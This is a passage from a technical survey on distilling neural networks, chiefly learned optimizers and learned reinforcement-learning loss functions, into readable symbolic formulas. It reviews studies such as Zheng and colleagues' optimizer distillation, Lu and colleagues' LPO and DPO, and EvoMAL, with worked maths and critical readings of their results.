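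The default can also pass over the correct formula. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do arithmetic and ran PySR on its answers. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the front, but the score favored a longer one. For multiplication, PySR chose

x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Tan and colleagues take the extra terms as a sign of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. That is possible, but it is hard to see why those errors would follow the sine of a three-digit number. The sine term may just fit a few large errors in the sample. Testing the formula on new inputs could settle this, because a real pattern would show up again.

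When the formula has to replace the network, the most accurate candidate on the front may be a better choice than the default, as it was in Goldie and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

### Matching gradients

A network sometimes learns the right quantity but represents it in a distorted form. For example, a network that decides whether points lie inside a circle could use the squared distance from the center, g = x² + y². It could also use exp(g), g³ or any other increasing function of g, with a threshold to match. A search on the network's raw outputs would have to find the distortion as well as g, and the distortion may not have a simple formula.

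Comparing gradients avoids the problem. These are gradients with respect to the inputs, x and y, instead of the weights. If the network computes φ(g) for some unknown function φ, the chain rule gives

∇φ(g) = φ′(g) ∇g

At any one point, φ′(g) is a single number. If it is positive, it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so dividing the gradient by its length removes it. For the exponential,

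∇exp(g) / |∇exp(g)| = exp(g)∇g / (exp(g)|∇g|) = ∇g / |∇g|

At the point (1, 2), for example, the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of exp(g) is about (297, 594). Dividing each by its length gives (0.447, 0.894) in both cases. A search can therefore score each candidate by how well its normalized gradients match the network's, without knowing φ. PySR users can program this comparison as a custom objective.

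The method has several limits. A decreasing φ reverses every gradient, so the comparison has to treat opposite directions as equal. Points where the gradient is zero must be left out because a zero gradient has no direction. With only one input, every normalized gradient is 1 or −1, which gives almost no information about the formula. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients jump from one piece to the next even when their outputs look smooth. The search also finds g but not φ, so replacing the network requires fitting φ separately, which is much easier because φ has only one input.

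### Other search methods

For very small formulas, a program can try every possibility. UDFS, which does this, recovered all 40 formulas in Kahlmeyer and colleagues' sample-size test from as few as five points per variable. But the number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the number of operators, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

Equation-learner (EQL) networks replace the search over trees with ordinary network training. In *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) built a network whose units compute squares, sines, products and similar functions. A penalty on the weights removes most of the connections during training, and the remaining ones give the formula. The penalty is roughly the square root of each weight's absolute value, so a weight of 0.04 adds 0.2 to the penalty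 and a weight of 4 adds only 2. This pushes small weights toward zero without shrinking large ones much.

The result depends heavily on the random starting weights. Kim and colleagues ran 20 trials for each formula and needed only one to succeed. They trained on inputs between −1 and 1 and tested between −2 and 2, where they could recognize the correct formula because it usually had a far smaller error than the others. This check is less useful in distillation, since the teacher may be wrong outside its training range. EQL is most useful when the formula has to be trained together with other networks. In one experiment, an image network and an EQL network learned jointly to add two handwritten digits.

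Tree searches and early EQL networks work best with few inputs. Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues (2024) designed *SymbolNet* for problems with 16 to 3,072 inputs. They gave every weight, input and operator its own threshold and trained the thresholds along with the weights. A weight has an effect only while its size exceeds its threshold, so it can drop out and later return. Users set the proportion they want removed. SymbolNet is a good choice when speed matters more than insight, because it is designed to produce compact expressions that run in under a microsecond on specialized hardware, for example to sort particle collisions. There may be no true formula to recover in such applications.

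Pretrained transformers, by contrast, learn in advance from huge numbers of artificial formulas and matching data, so they can output a formula for a new dataset almost immediately. But they depend heavily on the input range used in pretraining. When Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three of them points from x², all three did much worse once the inputs moved outside that range. A transformer is therefore more useful for supplying first guesses. Some hybrid systems pass the transformer's formulas to a search, and PySR also accepts starting formulas from the user.

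Symbolic metamodels, which Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed in 2019, use Meijer G-functions instead of choosing operators one by one. This family of functions includes exponentials, logarithms, powers and Bessel functions, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters to fit the network. The method suits smooth functions when the researcher has no good list of operators, but it can return a special function that few readers would recognize.

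### Formulas for one neighborhood

When a network is too complicated for a single formula, a local method can describe it only around one input, such as one loan application. The best-known local method, LIME, samples points around the input and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead, so the formula can represent curves and interactions.

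Tan and colleagues' version of SLIME collects the real data points nearest the chosen input and adds random points around it. It labels all of them with the network's outputs, gives nearby random points more weight than distant ones, and runs PySR. Tan and colleagues compared this method with LIME on eight datasets, at five inputs each.

Six of the datasets were classification problems, where the network outputs probabilities. At the chosen input, SLIME's probabilities were closer to the network's in 27 of 30 cases, LIME's were closer in one, and two were ties. Over the surrounding neighborhood, SLIME had the lower cross-entropy in 24 cases and LIME in four. Those four cases all came from the two datasets with the most inputs, 61 and 108, where a symbolic search has the most trouble. In one of them, SLIME's error was about 16, compared with 1.2 for LIME.

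On the two regression datasets, SLIME had a higher R² than LIME at all ten inputs. LIME's R² was negative at nine of them and as low as −74, but LIME ran with its default settings and may have fitted a wider region than the one used for scoring, so part of SLIME's advantage could come from the setup. SLIME's own R² was negative at four inputs, which means a constant would have predicted the network's output better there. The simplest formula in the comparison, −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅ for house prices, came from one of those four inputs, so users should check the local error before they trust a SLIME formula, however readable it is.

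### How often searches find the right formula

Benchmarks usually start from a known formula, generate data from it and test whether a program can recover it. Recovery requires an answer mathematically equivalent to the original formula, while accuracy requires only close predictions. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also count a formula as recovered if the answer differs from it only by an added constant or a constant factor.

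Accuracy is now very high on clean data. *MorphingNet* (2026) reaches an R² above 0.999 on 97% of the 130 known-formula problems in SRBench, a standard benchmark. Before a further step that looks for simpler structure, its formulas have a median of 59 operations and 216 constants, which makes them hardly easier to read than a small network.

Recovery is much less reliable. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that all known methods recover fewer formulas as formulas get more complex. They keep their benchmark's test formulas secret, partly because famous formulas probably appear in language models' training data. LLM-SRBench, a benchmark for language models, uses new and altered equations for the same reason.

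Results on historical scientific laws vary widely:

| | Cranmer | Aldeia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tested | 6 | 25 |
| Laws recovered | 7 of 9, by PySR | 1, by a method called ITEA |
| Computing per run | 8 cores, up to 1 hour | 1 core, up to 1 hour after tuning |
| Data | original units | standardized |
| What counted | any formula on the front, judged by eye | the formula closest to the law in accuracy and size |

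Aldeia and colleagues' benchmark, the 2025 update of SRBench, includes all nine of Cranmer's laws and also tested PySR, so the large gap must come mostly from the test conditions. Standardization probably made some laws harder to express. For example, Kepler's a^1.5 becomes (μ + σa)^1.5. Counting only the formula nearest in accuracy and size could also miss a correct one elsewhere on the front. On the other hand, Cranmer was testing his own program and acknowledges that he was more likely to have it running properly than the others. EQL, for instance, produced no usable formula in 29 of its 45 runs. PySR itself failed on Planck's radiation law and the Rydberg formula in every run.

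Noise makes recovery harder because a longer formula can fit the random errors. In Aldeia and colleagues' data on Hubble's law, which relates a galaxy's distance to its speed, the law does not fit perfectly, so a formula that fits more closely is often worse. MorphingNet's share of accurate fits fell from 97% to 70% at the highest noise level, and from 90% to 17% on 14 problems based on differential equations. For some of the methods compared in *EditSR* (2026), exact recovery fell faster than accuracy. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that PySR's recovery rate dropped toward zero as soon as the data contained noise. This is hard to reconcile with Cranmer's results because his data were also noisy, but he allowed small errors in the constants and looked at the whole front.

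A neural network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so a search for a formula that copies it faces little random noise. But a formula that copies the network also copies its errors, which is a problem for a researcher who wants the law behind the training data. These errors are systematic, so sampling more points from the network doesn't average them out.

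## Distilling learned optimizers

Most learned optimizers apply one small network separately to every weight, so the component to distill takes in some history for a single weight and returns one number, the update. The main difficulty is that this update can depend on every gradient since training began, unlike the force between two bodies, which depends only on their present state. A formula can use past gradients only if its inputs include information about them.

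Zheng and colleagues published the main study of this problem in 2022. Newer learned optimizers have surpassed the ones they distilled, but their experiments are still the main evidence on what is lost when a formula replaces a learned optimizer.

### From an LSTM to a formula

Zheng and colleagues first used a teacher designed by Andrychowicz and colleagues. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory is a set of numbers that it updates at each step. Zheng and colleagues meta-trained it by having it train LeNets, which are small image-recognition networks, to read handwritten digits.

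The researchers gave the search the latest 20 gradients, rescaled to a variance of 1, instead of the stored numbers. The permitted operators included arithmetic, squares, roots, powers and exponentials, which appear in ordinary optimizers, and functions that can limit large values, such as tanh and erfc. Gradients are often negative, so the researchers extended the square root to negative numbers by taking the root of the absolute value and keeping the sign.

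One of the resulting formulas was

Δx = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) × [erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σᵢ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1]

where Δx is the update, gₜ is the gradient at step t, and the sum runs over the 20 gradients with a constant cᵢ for each. It is easier to read in parts:

- The factor in front is a shrinking step size. If t is the plain step count, it falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.001 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100.
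- The sum combines past gradients, as momentum does in hand-designed optimizers.
- The expression erfc(z) − 1 is an S-shaped curve that stays between 1 and −1. For small z it is about −1.13z, so the weight moves against the combined gradient. For large z it levels off, so no update can exceed the current step size.

All of these are standard in hand-designed optimizers. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), researchers who analyzed learned optimizers without distilling them into formulas had also found momentum, clipping and step-size schedules.

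Unlike the teacher, the formula needs the step number t as an input. An LSTM can track elapsed time in its memory, but elapsed time can't be inferred from 20 recent gradients.

### Recovering known optimizers

Nobody knows the correct formula for a learned optimizer, so Zheng and colleagues first tested the search on optimizers with known formulas. They recorded gradients while training ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, and searched for formulas that would reproduce the updates each known optimizer would make.

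Momentum is a good example. With a decay of 0.6, it adds up past gradients and gives each one 0.6 times the weight of the next more recent one. The search returned

gₜ + 0.6gₜ₋₁ + 0.35gₜ₋₂ + 0.22gₜ₋₃ + 0.12gₜ₋₄ + 0.05 asinh(gₜ₋₅ + gₜ₋₆)

| Age of gradient, in steps | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.12 |
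| 5 | 0.078 | about 0.05, inside asinh |
| 6 | 0.047 | about 0.05, inside asinh |

The R² was 0.97. Momentum contains no asinh, but asinh(x) is close to x when x is small, so the spurious term roughly replaces the two missing ones. The approximation is poor only for large gradients, since asinh(10) is about 3. The formula omits all gradients older than six steps, which carry less than 3% of the total weight.

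The search recovered plain gradient descent exactly in 49 seconds. It also reached an R² of 0.98 on an invented rule that contained the exponential of an old gradient, e^g, but it returned 1 + g in place of that term. The two nearly agree when g is 0.1 (1.100 and 1.105) but are far apart when g is 2 (3 and 7.4). A high R² on typical gradients is therefore weak evidence of how a formula will respond to an unusually large one.

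Adam was harder to recover. After about 15 minutes, the search had found the right overall form, a weighted sum of gradients divided by the root of a weighted sum of squares, but it added asinh terms and reached an R² of only 0.89. The 20-step window may account for part of the error. The latest 20 gradients carry about 88% of the weight in a running average with a decay of 0.9, but only 2% with a decay of 0.999, the usual setting for Adam's average of squared gradients.

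In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues report much worse results on gradients from two smaller problems. The R² was 0.83 and 0.85 for momentum with a decay of 0.5, 0.46 and 0.54 for the plain LSTM, and only 0.25 and 0.31 for Adam. They present the momentum and Adam scores as further evidence that the fits are reliable, but this is hard to accept for Adam because the formulas missed at least two thirds of the variation in its updates. Since the search can miss Adam's rule this badly, a poor fit to a learned optimizer can't establish that the optimizer has no simple rule.

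### Measuring memory and complexity

Zheng and colleagues also used the formulas to compare optimizers, and defined two measures for the purpose. The temporal perception field is the average age of the gradients that a rule uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

Σᵢ i|cᵢ| / Σᵢ |cᵢ|

For momentum with a decay of 0.6, the coefficients are 0.6ⁱ. The numerator is 0.6/0.4² = 3.75 and the denominator is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the temporal perception field is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 steps. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so its field is 0. The recovered momentum formula would have a field of about 1.25 steps, because the search cut off the oldest gradients, which are weighted most heavily in the numerator.

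Mapping complexity is the complexity of the smallest formula whose error against the teacher stays below a chosen threshold. Gradient descent has a mapping complexity of 1. For momentum, the researchers estimate mapping complexity by counting the steps a gradient's weight takes to decay to 0.05, then squaring that count and halving the result. A decay of 0.6 gives about 17.

Both measures depend on what counts as an input. If Adam's running averages count as inputs, Adam has a temporal perception field of 0 and a mapping complexity of 1, because the only remaining step is multiplying by a step size. The memory and complexity are still part of the method, but they are in the computation that prepares the inputs.

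### Performance before and after distillation

Zheng and colleagues distilled six LSTM teachers. Two took raw gradients as input, and the other four took the current gradient and a running average of gradients, both scaled as in Adam. "Improved training" in the table means that meta-training started with short training runs, gradually lengthened them, and included imitation of existing optimizers. The researchers distilled each teacher on a small digit-recognition network and measured the loss on a deeper one.

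| Teacher | Temporal perception field, per input | Mapping complexity | Loss with teacher | Loss with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 25.2 | 182.9 | 0.23 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.26 |
| Raw gradients, improved training | 27.4 | 220.6 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Adam-type inputs | 5.3, 2.4 | 104.7 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| Adam-type inputs, improved training | 5.7, 3.1 | 121.4 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
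| Adam-type inputs, smaller LSTM | 5.5, 2.2 | 80.3 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Adam-type inputs, smaller LSTM, one extra input | 4.6, 2.0, 4.1 | 67.0 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

The formula did worse than its teacher in all six cases, although each difference was small compared with the spread. With Adam-type inputs, the average loss rose by 0.01 or 0.02. With raw gradients, it rose by 0.10 and 0.14, and both formulas ended at 0.33, so the benefit of improved training disappeared.

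The most likely explanation is memory. A teacher that takes raw gradients as input has to compute its own averages and keep them in the LSTM's state, which the formula doesn't have. When the inputs are running averages instead, the formula receives a summary of a long gradient history directly.

The temporal perception field values of 25.2 and 27.4 can't be right as they stand. The oldest gradient in a window of 20 is 19 steps old, so the field can't exceed 19. The two values must come from a longer window or a different calculation.

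Zheng and colleagues suggest that a longer memory goes with a lower loss among teachers with the same inputs, and that richer inputs allow a simpler rule to do better. Six teachers are too few to establish either pattern, but the second led to a practical improvement. The distilled formulas showed that the teacher with Adam-type inputs had learned a fairly simple rule, so the researchers shrank its LSTM, and the loss fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

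The best teacher, the small LSTM with the extra input, gave a formula of this form:

update = −Σₓ Σᵢ Wₓᵢ · γ tanh(xₜ₋ᵢ / γ)

The first sum covers the three inputs x, the second covers their recent values, and W holds the weights. The function γ tanh(x/γ) is close to x for small values and never exceeds γ in size, so the rule is a weighted sum of clipped inputs. The rule reproduced the teacher's updates with an R² of 0.88. Distillation produced the same form for three meta-training problems and for different random seeds.

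For the plain LSTM, the search produced a different form of formula on each of the three problems. One resembled Adam, while another took larger steps when the last two gradients had the same sign. The LSTM may have learned three different rules, but the fits were poor enough that the search may only have found three different approximations. For one of the problems, the researchers repeated the search without hyperbolic functions. The new formula looked quite different, yet the R² only fell from 0.54 to 0.53.

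### The ResNet-50 result

The study's best-known result concerns ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million weights. Zheng and colleagues meta-trained their best teacher for about three minutes on a function of ten variables and spent five hours distilling it into an equation. They then kept the equation's form and meta-trained its constants again on ResNet-50, which took up to 20 hours. The finished rule trained ResNet-50 to 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.31% for the best of 12 settings of SGD (gradient descent on small random batches of data).

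The difference amounts to nine of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the comparison gives no spread across repeated runs. It also doesn't measure distillation by itself, because the constants had been through a second round of training on the very network used in the test. The appendix separates the two steps:

| Problem used to meta-train the teacher | Accuracy straight after distillation | Accuracy after retraining the constants |
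|---|---|---|
| Function of ten variables | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 95.5% |

Immediately after distillation, the rule behind the headline result scored 91.3%, below all 12 SGD settings, the worst of which reached 92.12%. That is respectable for a rule derived from a ten-variable problem, but it took retraining to reach the headline result. Retraining did little to improve the poorer rules distilled from the plain LSTM, which scored 13.4%, 70.0% and 83.2% before retraining and 10.0%, 70.7% and 84.5% after it. Guessing would score 10%.

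Performance also depended heavily on the formula's size. Formulas of complexity 10, 100 and 200 reached 93.5%, 95.4% and 12.0%, respectively. The simplest was about two points behind the best, so someone who wanted a readable rule would lose little by choosing it.

Other comparisons in the study are mixed. On CIFAR-100, the rule beat the best SGD setting on MobileNetV2 (75.22% accuracy against 74.90%) but lost on the larger ResNet-152 (78.07% against 80.26%). Some of the baselines also look unreliable. In the plotted ResNet-50 runs, Adam stays at 10%, and an SGD setting that scores 95.31% in the table reaches only 78.34%. The SGD scores may differ because the plot shows final accuracy and the table shows the best accuracy during training.

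A test on BERT, a language model, was a fairer test of the rule's generality because it left the rule's constants unchanged. The rule beat AdamW on all six language tasks, for example by 91.53% to 89.15% at judging whether a film review is positive. However, AdamW ran at only one learning rate, 0.0005, which is about ten times the usual rate for fine-tuning BERT.

Zheng and colleagues left LSTM optimizers out of the large experiments because they need too much memory, so nobody knows how the formula compares with its teacher at that scale. The formula can also use a lot of memory. If it keeps 20 past values of three inputs, it stores 60 numbers for each weight, while Adam stores two.

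### Searching on the target task instead

Researchers who plan to retrain a formula's constants on the target task could also search for its form there. Song, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generalizable Symbolic Optimizer Learning* because rules found on small stand-in tasks often perform much worse on the real one. They used a trainable model built out of symbols, which converts directly into a formula.

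In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (July 2026), Finkelstein and Brum searched for update rules directly, with no teacher. They combined ten benchmark equations with three very small networks to make 30 tasks, and scored each candidate rule by training a network with it for ten passes through the data. The search beat the best tuned standard optimizer on 25 tasks, reducing error on those by 44% overall. Four of the five failures involved the largest network.

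These results are weaker than they sound. The search tried many rules on each task and reported the best score on that same task, so some of the best scores may be due to luck. Finkelstein and Brum leave repeating the runs with different random seeds to future work. The highest learning rate they allowed Adam was 0.0001, a tenth of the usual value, which is a serious disadvantage in such short runs. Adam was not the best standard optimizer on any of the tasks.

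The winning rules had no common form, though a few patterns recurred, such as a constant times the average gradient plus another constant. A rule with only these terms would set each weight at every step without using its current value, which might work for ten epochs on a tiny network but is unlikely to work on a large one. Zheng and colleagues' best formula came from a teacher that had already learned to optimize, and its form was much more consistent.

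### VeLO and its successors

Nobody appears to have published a symbolic distillation of VeLO, the best-known large learned optimizer, or of the optimizers that followed it. Google researchers released VeLO in 2022 after about 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training. According to *Celo* (2025), it has an LSTM with a hidden size of 512 and a bank of 256 small networks. The LSTM sets the blend of small networks for each part of the model being trained, and the blend computes the updates. A formula for one blend would describe the updates to only one part of the model at one point in training, so a complete account would also have to cover the LSTM and its memory. Goldie and colleagues had trouble distilling even much smaller optimizers when these had many inputs or a memory.

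Some developers of learned optimizers doubted early on that formulas would be enough. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) argues that not every computation suits symbolic regression, and that as tasks get harder, finding formulas for them begins to resemble program synthesis, which is notoriously difficult.

Newer optimizers may be easier to distill. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image-classification tasks. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, while VeLO failed to generalize to models above 600 million. Its learned part is a network with two layers of eight units. The network has no memory and instead reads running averages that ordinary code maintains. Zheng and colleagues' teacher networks lost the least performance when distilled if they used inputs of this type.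 The optimizer also rescales the network's output, so a formula would only need to get the relative sizes of the updates right.

The number of inputs would still be a problem. *PyLO* (2025) lists the inputs to a related optimizer, which include three running averages of the gradient, one of the squared gradient and three further averages. For now, developers are improving the networks instead of replacing them. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes a better way to meta-train them. The resulting version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, at training GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters.

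An optimizer from October 2026 is already partly a formula. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, compute each update as

Δθ = −Σₕ αₕSₕ

where each Sₕ is the average gradient over a separate stretch of the past. The stretches double in length, so six of them cover 63 steps, three times as many as Zheng and colleagues' window. A network with 37,389 parameters chooses the coefficients αₕ for groups of up to 256 weights. Across 12 tasks, the optimizer improved on Adam at its default settings by 5.3% on average, and tuning Adam for each task gained only 2.9%. For the two language models in that average, Adam still trained the input and output layers.

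The equation is easy to read, but its coefficients hold most of what the network has learned, and they change during training. When Choi and colleagues replaced them with equal coefficients after 5 or 15 steps and kept the overall scale, the total training loss over 200 steps rose by about 17%. Equal coefficients are a crude substitute, so a well-chosen fixed set might raise the loss less. A full distillation would need a second formula that predicts the coefficients from the state of training.

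## Distilling learned loss functions

The best-known distilled loss function is the one Lu and colleagues wrote by hand to replace a network that limits changes to an agent's policy. Unlike a learned optimizer, this network uses no history; its only inputs are two numbers, the probability ratio and the advantage.

### The drift function

Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A its advantage. An agent that simply maximized r × A would keep raising the probability of every action with a positive advantage. But it estimates the advantages from data collected under the old policy, so they become less reliable as the policy changes. Many algorithms therefore subtract a penalty for change, known as the drift function f:

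objective = r × A − f(r, A)

The agent maximizes the average of this over its sampled actions. (The loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed.)

A theory called Mirror Learning proves that the agent's expected return never falls from one update to the next, and eventually reaches the best possible value, if f meets three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the policy hasn't changed, so that r = 1.
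- Its slope is also zero at that point.

Because of the third condition, the penalty for a very small change in the policy is almost zero, so it can't stop the agent from taking a first step toward better actions. The proof assumes that each update maximizes the objective exactly. Real agents only take some gradient steps on a sample of data, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to them.

PPO's drift function is

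f(r, A) = ReLU((r − clip(r)) × A)

where clip(r) keeps r within a fixed range, here 0.8 to 1.2. For an action with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the penalty is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the objective is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The objective is also 2.4 at r = 1.2, so the agent gains nothing by going beyond that.

### Training a network in its place

Lu and colleagues built the three conditions into their network. Each of its eight inputs contains a factor of 1 − r or log r, so all are zero when r = 1. The network has no constant terms, so its output is also zero there. A final step subtracts one millionth and applies a ReLU, which prevents negative penalties and keeps the function flat around r = 1.

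They also added PPO's penalty to the network's output just before this final step, so training started close to PPO. If PPO's penalty had been the best possible, the network could have learned to add nothing.

Meta-training used a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. It ran for 672 rounds with a population of 32 candidate networks and took two days on four GPUs. The result is called Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). Networks trained on other tasks generally had similar features.

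LPO's performance depended heavily on starting from PPO. A second version, LPO-Zero, started from scratch and trained on several tasks with 350 TPU chips, also for two days. It learned to clip much as PPO does, though only for negative advantages, and it performed far worse than LPO. LPO is therefore better described as an improvement on a human design than as an independent discovery.

### From the network to two lines

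The researchers drew a heat map with r on one axis, A on the other, and color showing the slope of the objective with respect to r. Where the slope is positive, training raises the action's probability. They named two features:

- **Rollback.** When an action has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen a long way, the slope turns positive. PPO merely stops lowering the probability, but LPO pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying actions that look poor for the moment.
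- **Cautious optimism.** When an action has a positive advantage, LPO keeps raising its probability beyond PPO's cutoff, but with a weakening push. It eventually stops pursuing the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

The map also showed sharp spikes near r = 1, in the regions where the policy had moved against the advantage. Adding the spikes to the formula didn't improve performance, and LPO-Zero didn't have them. The researchers suspected that the spikes came from how they had built the network, and left them out of the formula.

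Their formula, DPO (Discovered Policy Optimisation), has one line for each sign of the advantage:

f(r, A) = ReLU((r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A / α))  if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = ReLU(A log r − β tanh(A log r / β))  if A < 0

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Both lines contain an expression of the form x − α tanh(x/α). For small x, tanh(x/α) is close to x/α, so the penalty is almost zero. For large x, the tanh levels off and the penalty grows as fast as x. In the first line, this eventually cancels the incentive to raise the probability. The second line uses log r, whose slope is 1/r. That is greater than 1 when r is below 1, so the penalty can outweigh the incentive and reverse it, which produces rollback.

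The slope of the objective makes the difference from PPO concrete. For a positive advantage and r above 1, it is

A × (1 − tanh²((r − 1)A / 2))

At A = 1 and r = 1.5, the tanh is tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.245. Its square is 0.06, so the slope is 0.94. For a negative advantage and r below 1, the slope is

A × (1 − tanh²(A log r / 0.6) / r)

At A = −1 and r = 0.5, tanh(1.155) ≈ 0.819, and its square is 0.67. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.34, so the slope is −1 × (1 − 1.34) = +0.34. PPO's slope is zero at both points.

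| Advantage | Ratio | Slope with PPO | Slope with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

At a ratio of 2, an advantage of 4 produces a weaker update than an advantage of 1. Lu and colleagues rescale advantages within each batch, so a value of 4 is extreme and quite likely to be a mistake.

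The table also shows that DPO lets the probability of a poor action fall further than PPO does before pushing it back up. The push reverses at a ratio of about 0.56 for an advantage of −1, 0.70 for −2 and 0.80 for −4, so the reversal comes sooner for actions that look worse. In LPO, this rollback begins at roughly PPO's lower clipping limit. DPO clearly has rollback too, but the researchers compared it with LPO by looking at plots and reported no measure of fidelity, so it is hard to say how closely the boundaries match.

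### How well the formula works

Lu and colleagues tested PPO, LPO and DPO on simulated robot tasks in the Brax physics simulator, with 10 random seeds each. DPO matched LPO, and both beat PPO on most tasks. They kept the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO, which if anything favored PPO. Ant was the only one of these tasks used to meta-train LPO. They also ran all three algorithms on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, to test them on tasks very different from Ant, again with 10 seeds and settings tuned for PPO.

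The formula also reproduced a side effect of the network. On Ant, agents trained with LPO or DPO continued to spread their choices more evenly across actions than agents trained with PPO. Nobody had fitted the formula to that behavior, so the match is some evidence that the two features account for most of what LPO does.

This is a single success under unusually favorable conditions. Experts in the field did the work by hand, and the function had only two variables, so one plot could show all of it. Lu and colleagues considered giving the network more inputs, such as measures of training progress, but decided against it partly because they would make the function harder to analyze. They also warn that LPO may have adapted to details of Brax's PPO code.

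Working by hand let the researchers test whether the spikes helped and drop them, whereas a search scored on fidelity would have favored formulas that reproduced them. Goldie and colleagues later distilled LPO automatically, with symbolic regression.

A follow-up study shows that even one more input makes the manual approach harder. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the drift network the fraction of training completed as an additional input and meta-trained it on MinAtar's version of Space Invaders instead of Ant. Early in training, the learned function resembled LPO, with rollback for negative advantages and no clipping for positive ones. By the end, it applied rollback to positive advantages and didn't clip negative ones, so the agent explores first and becomes cautious later.

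This version outperformed both LPO and PPO across the Brax and MinAtar tasks, although the comparison used only three seeds. A fixed formula such as DPO can't make that switch. Jackson and colleagues described the switch using heat maps from the beginning, middle and end of training, but did not write a formula for it.

### Starting from a formula

EvoMAL takes the opposite route. It evolves a formula first and then turns the formula into a trainable network. There is no teacher, so this is direct search and not distillation, but it deals with a weakness of direct search that distillation avoids, the difficulty of finding good constants. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, applied it to ordinary prediction tasks, where the loss compares a prediction p with a correct answer y. The method has five steps:

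1. Generate 25 random expression trees from p, y, the constants 1 and −1, and 12 operators. If a tree lacks p or y, replace one of its ends with an operation on both.
2. Turn each tree into a network by putting an adjustable weight on every connection. The weights start close to 1, so the network initially computes almost the same thing as the tree.
3. Train a model for one step with this loss, measure the result with a standard loss, and use the gradient to adjust the weights. Repeat this 250 times.
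4. Score the loss by using it to train a model for 500 steps.
5. Breed new trees from the best ones, and continue for 50 generations.

With weights added, the tree for squared error, (y − p)², becomes (w₃(w₁y − w₂p))². If w₁ falls to 0.9 and the other weights stay at 1, the loss is lowest when the prediction is 90% of the correct answer. The network is still a formula with constants, so it doesn't need to be distilled afterward. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast and Efficient Local Search for Genetic Programming Based Loss Function Learning* that the time to convert a tree into a network grows only linearly with the tree's size.

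Training the weights takes most of the time. For one large image network, a full search took 67 hours on one GPU, compared with about one hour without step 3. But an earlier method, which tuned the constants with a second evolutionary search, needed about 171 GPU-days for a task that took EvoMAL 1.7 GPU-days.

The 2022 experiments also compared formulas with a loss function in the form of a small neural network. The researchers learned both kinds on CIFAR-10 and then used them, unchanged, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs instead of ten. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy as the standard loss:

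| Model trained | Cross-entropy | Neural loss | EvoMAL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.6% | 77.4% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 30.3% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| AllCNN-C | 28.3% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 24.7% | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| PreResNet | 29.1% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| WideResNet | 22.9% | 24.5% | 22.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 31.8% | 34.0% | 31.7% |

The formulas did better than the neural losses in six of the seven cases, and they never failed badly. But they improved only slightly on cross-entropy, and in two cases they did worse than cross-entropy. The comparison doesn't show that distilling a neural loss would make it transfer better, because the formulas came from a separate search.

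### What the evolved formulas revealed

Raymond and colleagues found that complicated formulas usually performed worse than simple ones. Many formulas for classification were variants of cross-entropy. Several formulas for predicting quantities used square roots, which reduce the influence of very large errors.

The most useful finding came from a formula that seemed to penalize correct answers. If p is the probability that a model gives to the correct class, the formula is essentially

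|log(φp)|

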